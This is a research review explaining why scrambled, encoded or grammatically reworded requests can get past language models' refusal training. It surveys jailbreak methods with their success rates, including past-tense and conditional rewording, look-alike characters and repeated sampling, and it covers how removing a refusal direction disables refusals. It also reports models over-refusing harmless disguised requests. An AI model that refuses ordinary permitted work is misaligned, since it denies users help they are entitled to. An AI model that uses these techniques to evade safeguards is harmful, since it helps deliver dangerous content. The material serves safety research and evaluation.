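# Why distorted wording can get past a language model's refusal training while its meaning survives

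## How refusals are trained and what counts as distorted wording

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers who release them as assistants usually train them to decline harmful requests, a behaviour known as refusal. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may still answer it once someone has scrambled its letters, changed its grammatical form or encoded it, even though the meaning can still be recovered. A prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks use role play or persuasion, but this report covers those that change only the wording. They matter for security and for the more general question of what a model has learned when it has learned to refuse.

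### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often whole words and otherwise parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. A common word such as "located" is probably a single token, while the misspelling "lcoated" will probably be split into several. A change that a human reader barely notices can therefore alter the model's input considerably.

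Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text of every kind, including web pages, program code and scientific papers. Post-training, which is much smaller, then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Few companies publish the proportions, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for Olmo 3, a family of models with fully open training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by two shorter stages to strengthen skills such as mathematics and the handling of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. The gap in training time is narrower. For the larger of the two Olmo 3 sizes, everything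 before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, partly because the developers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass a check. The model learns refusals largely from examples that pair a harmful request with a reply declining it. In the fine-tuning data for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, three safety collections supply 89,642 of 2,268,468 examples, or about 4%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts the figure at roughly 110,000 of 2.1 million, or about 5%, for the version that answers without written-out reasoning. These figures overstate the number of harmful requests because one of the collections, CoCoNot, also covers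 incomplete questions and tasks beyond a model's abilities, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) describe in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

Even a small share of safety examples in the training data can prevent harmful answers to requests with familiar wording. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, on data in which only 1% of the examples concerned safety. They then gave it 100 harmful commands, ten times each. It never gave a harmful answer, while a comparison model trained without safety examples gave at least one harmful answer to 38 of the commands. The safety examples were also commands, so this result covers only a form of request that the safety training had included.

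For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted safe-completion training, an alternative to plain refusal training that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether to answer or refuse the request. OpenAI reported gains in both safety and helpfulness. In principle, this method depends less on recognizing a bad request by its wording.

### Three judges of a request

Whether a distorted request succeeds depends on up to three judgments that are easy to confuse. The model must recover what the text asks for, and it must fail to refuse. If the system has an input filter, a separate program or model that checks the request before the main model answers it, the filter must also fail to block the request.

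Distortion can be too slight or too severe to work. The model may still refuse a slightly altered request, and it cannot understand a severely altered one well enough to give a harmful answer. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) accounts for the second case by recording "unclear" outcomes as well as refusals and on-topic answers. An outcome was unclear if the model had not understood the altered prompt or had answered some other question.

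Filters and refusal training can fail for different reasons. A filter may be a word list or a small model, which may be unable to interpret text that the larger model can. Wei and colleagues therefore argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because attackers can otherwise exploit abilities that the simpler mechanism lacks. A failed refusal is harder to explain, because the same network that fails to refuse has already interpreted the request correctly.

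### One sentence in several forms

Syntax is the order and grammatical form of the words in a sentence. A request's meaning here is what it asks for, so two requests have the same meaning if the same answer would satisfy both. The table shows a harmless question in each of the relevant forms.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? |
| Scrambled letters | Wehre is Prais lcoated? |
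| Shuffled words | Paris located where is? |
| Another grammatical form | Tell me where Paris is located. |
| Base64 | "Paris" becomes "UGFyaXM=" |
| Substituted characters | Wh3re is P4ris loc4ted? |

The answer to all of them is "In northern France." Shuffling the words and changing the grammatical form are syntactic distortions. Scrambling letters changes spelling rather than syntax, but it belongs with them because the words remain recognizable. Base64, which encodes data using 64 common characters, and character substitution are forms of obfuscation because they hide a text's meaning from a reader or a filter.

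Unlike the other distortions, a change of grammatical form hides nothing. Any English speaker understands "Tell me where Paris is located", and Klerings and colleagues point out that people vary their phrasing this way all the time without meaning to get around a safeguard. Judging whether the meaning is the same also needs the most care here. "Where was Paris located?" has the same answer as the original, but it is about the past, and with other subjects that difference could matter.

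### Two explanations for failed refusals

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways in which safety training fails, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would go against what the model learned from the other training. Role-play prompts often create this conflict.

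The other is mismatched generalization, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. A model may therefore learn to follow instructions written in an unusual way without ever having seen a refusal of one. Distorted wording is mainly an example of this second failure, and Base64 was Wei and colleagues' leading example. They offered this explanation as a hypothesis, since they could query the commercial models they tested but not inspect the training data. The figures for Olmo 3 at least show the imbalance between pretraining and safety training that the hypothesis requires. Wei and colleagues also doubted that scale alone would help, because a larger model gains abilities whether or not anyone extends its safety training to match.

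Translation changes every word of a request but keeps its meaning, so it can test whether refusals depend on wording. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) put 200 harmful requests to several open models in English and in translation, using a set that spans 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct answered none of the English requests but 13.7% of the translated ones, as mismatched generalization would predict. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered 13.0% in English but only 5.3% in translation, and Qwen3.5-27B answered 0.5% or fewer in both. Unfamiliar wording therefore does not always make a model more likely to answer. A model that knows a language poorly may fail to understand the request, though these figures cannot show whether that happened with Llama. Qwen's result suggests that the gap between English and translated requests can be closed or nearly closed.

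### Looking inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a model misread a request or read it correctly and failed to refuse, so they examine the residual stream. This is a vector, or long list of numbers, that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer of the network reads the vector and adds its own result to it. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so the further a vector lies along a direction, the more strongly the text has that property.

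A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from these internal activations. The one that Klerings and colleagues built is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the activations for harmful training requests, did the same for harmless ones, and scored each new request by comparing angles:

score = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here h is the activation for the new request, each μ is one of the two averages, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is larger when they point in more similar directions. The probe averages the score over all layers and labels the request harmful if the result is zero or more. Researchers can train such a probe on one kind of wording and test it on another. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

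To establish use, one has to intervene, and the best-known intervention on refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations of each group just after the end of the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a candidate refusal direction r. They could then change the residual stream x in two ways:

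removing the direction: x′ = x − (x · r) r

adding the direction: x′ = x + αr

The product x · r measures how far x lies along r, so the first operation removes that component and leaves the rest of x unchanged. In the second operation, α sets how far x moves along r. Arditi and colleagues tried both on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests from another set of 100.

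A model might represent the meaning of a distorted request correctly and still not refuse it, because the wording left this signal weak. The model's behaviour alone could not reveal that cause. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work that distinguishes a separate harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents the content as harmful.

The 2024 paper's claim that a single direction controls refusal holds up well for switching safety refusals on and off, but it is too simple to describe everything a model does when it declines a request. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal, according to the review of this work in *Minionese* (2026). Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. Many pairs differed substantially, with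 typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, where identical directions would give 1. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Removing the safety direction mostly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined some 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The number depends on how many attempts each request gets. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one occasion and an answer on the next. ASR@10 counts a request as a success if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts would be

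1 − (1 − p)^K

A request with a 10% chance per attempt would then succeed within ten attempts about 65% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a more extreme case, in which a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, even though no single attempt is more likely to work. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the formula is only a guide to how fast the overall chance of success can rise.

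They also measured the effect on unaltered requests. Llama 2-7B answered none of 50 plainly worded harmful requests in one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it answered 100% of them if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer, and 50% as judged by a second language model that rated how specific and convincing each reply was. One author who read the replies informally estimated about 42%. Ten attempts at a distorted request should therefore be compared with ten at the plain version, as Klerings and colleagues do in their results.

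The choice of scoring method matters especially when the wording is distorted. In the same study, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase-matching method and 2.7% by the language model's ratings. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 of the replies from a model called Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna had more or less read those requests, but had neither refused nor answered them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates compare unlike quantities. A difference between two kinds of distortion is most informative when one study measured both using the same requests, number of attempts and scoring method.

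## Scrambled letters and words: how a model recovers the meaning

Most people can read "Wehre is Prais lcoated?" without much trouble, an effect known as typoglycemia. Jumbling the inner letters of words does make reading harder, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) point out in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, although a popular internet meme claims that letter order makes no difference as long as the first and last letters stay in place. A language model would seem to have a harder time than people do, since even a small misspelling can change the tokens it receives.

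### How much scrambling a model can undo

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, built a test suite called Scrambled Bench to measure how much scrambling the models of the time could undo. Models had to restore scrambled sentences in one task and answer normally spelled multiple-choice questions from scrambled evidence in the other. Most of the text came from news quizzes of March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorized.

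The harshest scrambling put all the letters of a word in random order, so "located" might become "dtoclae". A milder kind kept the first letter in place ("ldtcoae"), and the mildest kept the first and last ("ltcaoed").

To score the first task, Cao and colleagues used edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The recovery rate is the share of this distance that the model removes:

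recovery rate = (distance before − distance after) / distance before

"Before" is the edit distance between the scrambled sentence and the original, and "after" is the distance between the model's version and the original. (The printed formula reverses the two distances in the numerator, but the reported figures follow the version given here.) "Wehre is Prais lcoated?" is six edits from the correct question, two for each misspelled word. If a model returned "Where is Pairs located?", two edits would remain and the recovery rate would be 4/6, or 67%. The rate is negative if the model's version is further from the original than the scrambled sentence was.

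The table gives the recovery rates with every eligible word scrambled and no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | All letters moved | First letter kept | First and last kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78% | 86% | 91% |
| text-davinci-003 | 19% | 70% | 82% |
| Falcon-180b | below 0 | 58% | 83% |
| Llama-2-70b | below 0 | 42% | 71% |

All five models could restore much of a sentence whose words kept their first and last letters. Only the March 2023 version of GPT-4 did almost as well when every letter moved, reducing the average distance from the original sentence from about 135 edits to 5.5. Its recovery rate fell below 95% only when Cao and colleagues scrambled just 20% of the words. Those scrambled sentences were only about 27 edits from the originals, so the 1.7 edits that remained were a larger share of the starting distance.

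On the question-answering task, GPT-4 answered 97.7% of questions correctly with normal evidence and 93.4% with every word of the evidence scrambled. It still got 62.1% right when random letters replaced the words, because some answers were easy to guess. Normal evidence therefore raised its score by 35.6 percentage points and scrambled evidence by 31.2, or 87.8% as much. Cao and colleagues describe this as GPT-4 keeping 87.8% of its performance, but the figure measures only the benefit of having the evidence. For Llama-2-70b, scrambled evidence gave 34% of the benefit of normal evidence.

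Cao and colleagues scrambled the questions themselves, using mathematical word problems, which is closer to a distorted request. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. In one published answer, GPT-4 first wrote the problem out in normal spelling and then solved it.

Cao and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's training, but they imitated a possible cause by further training Llama-2-13b on encyclopedia articles with some of the words scrambled. The model then recovered part of the fully scrambled sentences, which the much larger Falcon-180b could not do without examples. Training on swaps of neighbouring letters, which resemble real typing errors, worked about as well for sentences whose words kept their first and last letters. Ordinary web text contains many such errors, so pretraining may unintentionally teach part of this skill, which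 would fit mismatched generalization.

### Why scrambling loses so little information

Few English words consist of the same letters as another word, so the letters usually identify a word even in the wrong order. Sperduti and Moreo counted the exceptions in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words with 1,094,782 distinct word forms. If only the inner letters are scrambled, 1,372 of these forms (0.12%) become indistinguishable from another, as "form" does from "from". If all the letters are scrambled, 13,904 (1.27%) do, including "who" and "how".

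These percentages weight common and rare words equally. Multiplying the number of ambiguous forms by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences when only inner letters move, or roughly one word in 40 of running text. When all letters move, it gives about 36 million, or more than one word in three. Full scrambling therefore makes context much more necessary than the vocabulary percentages suggest.

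Context usually settles which word was meant. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each ambiguous word in its sentence and had BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, choose among the possible originals. It chose correctly 96.58% of the time for words with the same inner letters and 97.01% for words with the same letters in any order. BERT rarely confused "form" and "from", because they play such different roles in a sentence. It had more trouble with words of the same grammatical type, and chose "sceptre" more than half the time when the right answer was "spectre".

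Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal text and others on text with the letters of longer words in alphabetical order. The model trained on normal text averaged 0.712 across a standard set of language tasks. Sorting the inner letters lowered the average to 0.675, and sorting all the letters lowered it to 0.694. The altered text evidently still contained most of what the tasks required. However, sorting gives a word the same new spelling every time, so these models could learn the new spellings like ordinary vocabulary. A model trained on normal text has to process a random scramble it may never have seen.

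### Letters and context

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Word Form Matters* that models rely more on a scrambled word's letters than on its context to recover its meaning. They scrambled single words inside sentences, keeping the first and last letters in place, and replaced varying numbers of the surrounding words with underscores. Then, in Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, they compared the vector for the intact word with the vector at the scrambled word's last token. A higher cosine similarity between the two meant that the model had reconstructed the word better.

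The degree of scrambling made a large difference. The vectors were nearly identical by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were out of order, but their similarity reached only about 0.5 when all the inner letters were. Removing the context made hardly any difference, even for the most heavily scrambled words.

The two studies' results are compatible because the studies tested different things. BERT was given an intact context and a short list of candidates, but never a scrambled word. The Llama models were given the scrambled word, and the question was whether they needed anything else. *Word Form Matters* used only words of at least ten letters, such as "relationship", which rarely have anagrams, so there was little need for context to identify the word. Llama models also process text from left to right, so the vector at the scrambled word cannot reflect anything that comes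 after it. The letters narrow the possibilities, often to a single word, and a model can use context to choose when more than one remains.

### From fragments to whole words

Neither study explains how a model recovers a word from a few odd tokens. This process, called detokenization, involves both main parts of a layer. The attention block brings in information from other token positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

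Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied detokenization mainly in Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". After each layer, they checked which entry in the model's vocabulary most resembled the vector at the last piece. At the best layer, about halfway through the network, the closest match was the original word in more than 80% of cases, which shows that the vector at the last piece had usually come to represent the whole word. Leaving out the preceding text lowered the rate only slightly, which fits the finding that context contributes little.

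The model recovered a word less often when it contained a single typing error than when it was spelled correctly but cut into pieces. Kaplan and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, then let the tokenizer split the result. At the best layer, the vector matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, and 66% of the words matched in at least one layer.

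Many longer words have no token of their own, so there is no vocabulary entry to compare them with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layer, the model repeated 64% of the words, even though it had never received this kind of vector as input. About 23% of the words could not be recovered from any layer.

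Kaplan and colleagues described two steps. In the first few layers, attention gathers information from a word's earlier pieces at the position of its last piece. Feed-forward blocks then supply a representation of the whole word, which the researchers likened to looking it up in an "inner lexicon". To test the second step, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs occurred in only about 5% of the layers, but deleting them cut the recovery rate from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had almost no effect.

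The deletions also changed the model's answers. When asked for the capital of a country whose name was split in two, the model was right 88% of the time. Random deletions reduced its accuracy to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model therefore uses the reconstructed word when it answers, which could not have been established from the resemblance between vectors.

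### What happens in layer 1

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located these steps more precisely. They also split words that normally form a single token. To measure success, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the intact word, both taken near the end of the network. When the two were very similar, the model usually behaved as if it had received the intact word.

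Where a word is split can greatly affect whether a model recovers it. Given "ad|vanced", Llama-2-7B predicted nearly the same next words as for "advanced", such as "technology". Given "advance|d", which keeps the related word "advance" whole, it predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the final "d" began a new word, "draft" or "diet".

To find out which part of the network was responsible, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which means copying an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They paired a split that worked with one that failed. For example, "po|or" and "err|or" have the same last piece, but the model reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. When they copied the attention output at the last piece from the "po|or" run into the "err|or" run, the vector at that piece shifted towards "poor". Across more than 6,000 such pairs, copying this one output in layer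 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful run.

Pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", gave the opposite result. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention passed on almost the same information about "fo" in both runs. Copying the feed-forward block's output closed 53%. So attention sends a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the last piece to form the word. The signal is weak and does not represent the finished word. Most of it comes from three of the layer's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block.

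This account corrects the earlier one on timing and on what the second step does. Kaplan and colleagues placed detokenization in the early to middle layers, but Busigin and Pinter found that, for words split into two pieces, most of the necessary information was in place by layer 2. The difference comes partly from what they measured, because a vector can contain enough information to determine a word long before it resembles that word's vocabulary entry.

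Busigin and Pinter also conclude that layer 1's feed-forward block composes the word continuously rather than looking up a stored entry. When they gradually increased the block's output from zero to its normal strength, the reconstruction improved smoothly. However, they scaled the output after the block had produced it, and scaling a retrieved vector might improve the reconstruction just as smoothly, so the experiment doesn't rule out the older lookup view. Kaplan and colleagues had also described their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors combining to form a word, so the two accounts are closer than the word "lookup" suggests.

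The same division of labour appeared in all 12 models that Busigin and Pinter examined, from eight model families. The number of layers it took depended on how the model tracks token positions. Models with rotary encoding, which makes the distance between tokens directly available to attention, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Words split into more pieces took more layers, but not proportionally more. In Llama-2-7B, even words in six pieces were mostly complete by layer 6, because the pieces in between passed the signal along.

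A simple probe could usually tell well reconstructed words from badly reconstructed ones as early as layer 2 of Llama-2-7B. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in natural sentences. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of cases, which would have been harder to classify.

### From split words to scrambled ones

The best explanation of detokenization covers words that are correctly spelled but oddly divided. Busigin and Pinter needed an intact single-token version of each word for comparison, and they did not test misspellings. Kaplan and colleagues tested misspellings, but with one error per word. In a fully scrambled word, the tokens may contain none of the original letter sequences. To recover "located" from "dtoclae", a model would need information about how its tokens are spelled and which word uses those letters. The two-step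 account does not explain how the model would combine this information.

The evidence on heavy scrambling is also more mixed. In *Word Form Matters*, the similarity between the scrambled and the intact word rose steadily through the layers of the two smaller Llama models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it fell again in the later layers for heavily scrambled words, which suggests the model had begun to treat them as something else. Cao and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of Llama-2-70b to predict the answers to questions about scrambled dialogues. When every letter was out of order, the probes' results across layers looked much like those for random letters.

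GPT-4 could read such text, but researchers outside OpenAI cannot inspect its activations. The clearest example of the ability and the clearest explanation of a mechanism come from different models and involve different kinds of damage to the text. A capable model may work out some words only at later positions, once it has more context, or only as it writes them in its answer. These experiments don't directly support either possibility.

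Llama-2-7B assembles a split word in its first few layers, which leaves most of the network to respond to the meaning. If such a model answers a mildly distorted harmful request that it would normally refuse, the cause is probably how the later layers process the recovered words, rather than a delay in recovering them.

### Shuffled words

Shuffling the words of a sentence leaves each word intact, so detokenization can proceed as usual, but the information in the word order is lost. Sometimes this hardly matters, as with "Paris located where is?", which has only one sensible reading. But "Is Paris larger than Lyon?" and "Is Lyon larger than Paris?" contain the same words, so once they are shuffled nobody can tell which question the writer meant.

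Research on this began with models such as BERT. Sinha and colleagues (2021) and Pham and colleagues (2021) found that these models kept high accuracy on language-understanding tasks after the words had been shuffled. *Word Form Matters* interprets this as a sign that the models relied on which words occur together rather than on syntax. Sinha and colleagues also pretrained models on shuffled text, with comparable or better results, according to *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025). The title of a paper by Abdou and colleagues (2022), *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*, has a different emphasis.

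Newer models' activations do reflect the loss of grammar. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the activations for normal and shuffled sentences in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The two sets of activations are close together but gradually separate through the layers. A model can therefore represent a shuffled sentence as similar in content to the original and still distinguish the two.

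Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models on shuffled text in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, though the text was the models' own reasoning rather than a user's request. They had three models work through competition problems, shuffled the reasoning, and made each model state an answer immediately. The table shows the models' accuracy on mathematics and programming problems.

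| Model | Mathematics, original order | Mathematics, words shuffled | Programming, original order | Programming, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.7% | 89.7% | 63.5% | 27.2% |

Two of the models did just as well on mathematics when the words of the entire argument were in random order. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the reasoning usually contains the final answer and the model only had to pick out the right number. When Chen and colleagues masked the digits, accuracy fell to zero. Programming is a better test of whether order matters, since rearranging a program's parts changes what it does or breaks it, and every model did much worse on it. Requests lie somewhere in between, because shuffling usually preserves the topic but may lose the details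 of who should do what to whom.

Shuffling tokens instead of words did far more damage, reducing accuracy on the mathematics problems to between 1% and 16%. This is consistent with the early layers building words from neighbouring pieces, because token shuffling scatters those pieces across the text.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of the OLMo model with only pretraining. It scored 78.3% on mathematics with the words shuffled, almost the same as the version with post-training. The model could therefore handle shuffled words before it learned to follow instructions or to refuse, as the mismatched generalization explanation assumes for abilities of this kind.

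### Refusal of misspelled and scrambled requests

Researchers have measured how well models read scrambled text more thoroughly than how reliably they refuse unsafe requests written that way. The broadest evaluation that includes misspelling is *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024). Its basic version has 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, all written as commands. Xie and colleagues then rewrote every request in 20 ways, including misspellings, slang, questions, translations and ciphers, producing another 8,800 prompts. They tested more than 50 models and found that such changes could noticeably alter how often a model refused.

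Their scoring suits distorted text fairly well. A reply counted as compliance only if it contained substantial content that helped with the request. A reply that only corrected the spelling, or agreed to help but offered nothing useful, counted as a refusal. This avoids the inflated success rates that come from looking only for stock refusal phrases, but it also means a model can earn a good score because it did not understand the request.

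Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that a high refusal rate can be misleading. They sent four models both harmful and harmless requests, first in plain text and then with look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters. In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were disguised, it refused 99% of both. A test with only harmful requests would have suggested a small improvement in safety, even though the model had stopped distinguishing between the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B looks slightly less safe than Llama because it refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests, but it refused only 30% of the harmless ones.

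Scrambled letters could produce the same illusion, so a test of them needs to include harmless requests with the same scrambling and check that the model can read the text at all. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could undo full scrambling almost perfectly, but Llama-2-70b failed to. If both models refused a fully scrambled harmful request, GPT-4 might have recognized the harm, while Llama might have been unable to make out the words.

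Results on harmful requests do not show that reasoning by itself makes refusals more reliable, although a model that writes out its reasoning can restore the spelling before it answers and might then notice what the request asks for. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off and changed nothing else. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose at all four sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion one. Latif and colleagues judged the reasoning separately from the answer, since a model can give harmful help in its visible reasoning and then refuse.

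Random misspellings can also make a harmful answer more likely over many attempts, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* showed that repeating an unaltered request can do the same.

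## Changing the grammatical form of a request

Changing the grammatical form of a request leaves every word legible. If a model refuses a command but answers the same request phrased as a question, the failure must lie in what triggers a refusal, not in the model's ability to read the request.

The past tense was the first such change to attract wide attention. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned 100 harmful requests into past-tense questions. GPT-4o answered 1% of the original requests, but 57% of the rewritten ones on the first attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. The last figure was 65% according to a second judge model. The future tense was less effective, particularly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 53% of the requests in the past tense and 5% in the future tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought the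 past tense worked mainly because such requests were unlike the examples in refusal training, which would make this a case of mismatched generalization.

Some commercial models still had this weakness a year later. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against a range of jailbreaks and found them generally robust, but most vulnerable to requests put in the past tense. OpenAI's own o3 resisted these requests better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more consistently.

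The original requests were commands, so the past-tense versions changed both the tense and the type of sentence. Either change could have been responsible.

### Eight forms of one request

Klerings and colleagues tested the two changes separately and added several others. They used the same 100 harmful requests, along with 100 requests on related topics that look harmful at first but aren't. All 200 were commands, or imperatives. A language model rewrote each in seven other forms, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

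The table illustrates the forms with a harmless request. The figures are for Gemma-2 2B, a small model whose internals Klerings and colleagues later examined. They come from one attempt per request, with the model always generating the most likely next token.

| Form | Harmless example | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to bake bread. | 0 | 25 |
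| Statement | I would like to know how to bake bread. | 2 | 30 |
| Conditional | If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it? | 24 | 8 |
| Nominalized (verb turned into a noun) | What is the method for the baking of bread? | 21 | 13 |
| Present-tense question | How do people bake bread? | 11 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | How did people bake bread? | 17 | 17 |
| Future-tense question | How will people bake bread? | 12 | 16 |
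| Passive question | How is bread baked? | 10 | 8 |

Both parts of the past-tense rewriting had an effect. Turning the commands into present-tense questions led to 11 harmful answers, and putting the questions in the past tense raised the number to 17. The model refused commands and statements most often, whether the request was harmful or harmless, so its refusals depended on grammatical form as well as content.

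In their main evaluation, Klerings and colleagues tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two sizes from each of eight families. They gave each model ten attempts at every version of a request. The conditional was the worst form for all 16 models. Compared with the command, it raised ASR@10 by amounts ranging from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 points in Apertus 8B. Larger models were not consistently safer, and in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families the increase was greater for the larger model.

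The same one of the seven forms came out worst every time, so luck is unlikely to have exaggerated the difference much, even though the worst form was chosen after seeing the results. The number of attempts matters more. In Gemma-2 2B, the gap between commands and the worst form was 24 points on a single attempt and 60 points over ten. The larger figure applies to a user who keeps trying.

A separate model, WildGuard, scored the replies, counting one as a success only if it both complied and contained harmful content. The researchers labelled 120 replies themselves and agreed with WildGuard on 91.7% of them. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard had recorded a refusal where the researchers saw compliance, so the published success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

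### Does the request still mean the same?

Some of these rewritings change what the user is asking for. A user who types "Write a birthday poem" is asking for a poem, while one who types "How would someone write a birthday poem?" is asking for advice on writing one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this problem with OpenAI's o1 models, which sometimes gave general information on how to write an article instead of the article itself.

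Putting a request in the past tense can also turn it into a real history question. In one exchange that OpenAI published as a failure, both Claude models answered a question about how people promoted racism in the past by describing segregation laws and propaganda, much as a school textbook might. In another, o4-mini answered a question about past dishonesty with detailed advice that would still work today. Treating the question as history is a mistake only in the second exchange.

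Some of the measured gap may therefore arise because models are reasonably answering a milder question. WildGuard's requirement that a reply contain harmful content excludes the most innocent replies, but meeting it does not show that a reply would have served the original request. This matters less for requests that already ask for an explanation, such as the one about bread.

### Whether the model still registers the harm

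A model might answer a reworded request because it no longer recognizes the request as dangerous. Klerings and colleagues tested this with the simple probe described earlier. They computed the probe's averages for harmful and harmless requests from the command forms of 70% of the requests, then tested it on all eight forms of the remaining 30%. The probe was right about 70% of the time on commands and about as often on the other forms, although the models' willingness to answer varied greatly between forms.

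They concluded that the models represent harm equally well in every form and that some other signal must determine whether the models refuse. The probe is too inaccurate to support a conclusion that strong. Guessing would be right half the time, so a probe with 70% accuracy could miss a modest loss of the harm signal. That accuracy is also an average over all test requests, so it doesn't show that the model registered the harm in the particular requests it answered. The low accuracy may partly reflect the test's difficulty, because the harmless requests were designed to resemble the harmful ones.

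Probes can also learn to detect phrasing instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that identified harmful requests almost perfectly in familiar data but failed on new datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on one of them. When the researchers replaced the dangerous parts of harmful requests with harmless ones and kept the sentence structure, a probe recognized only about 21% of the results as harmless. Rephrasing the same harmless content raised this to 96%, because the probe had largely learned how the instructions were phrased.

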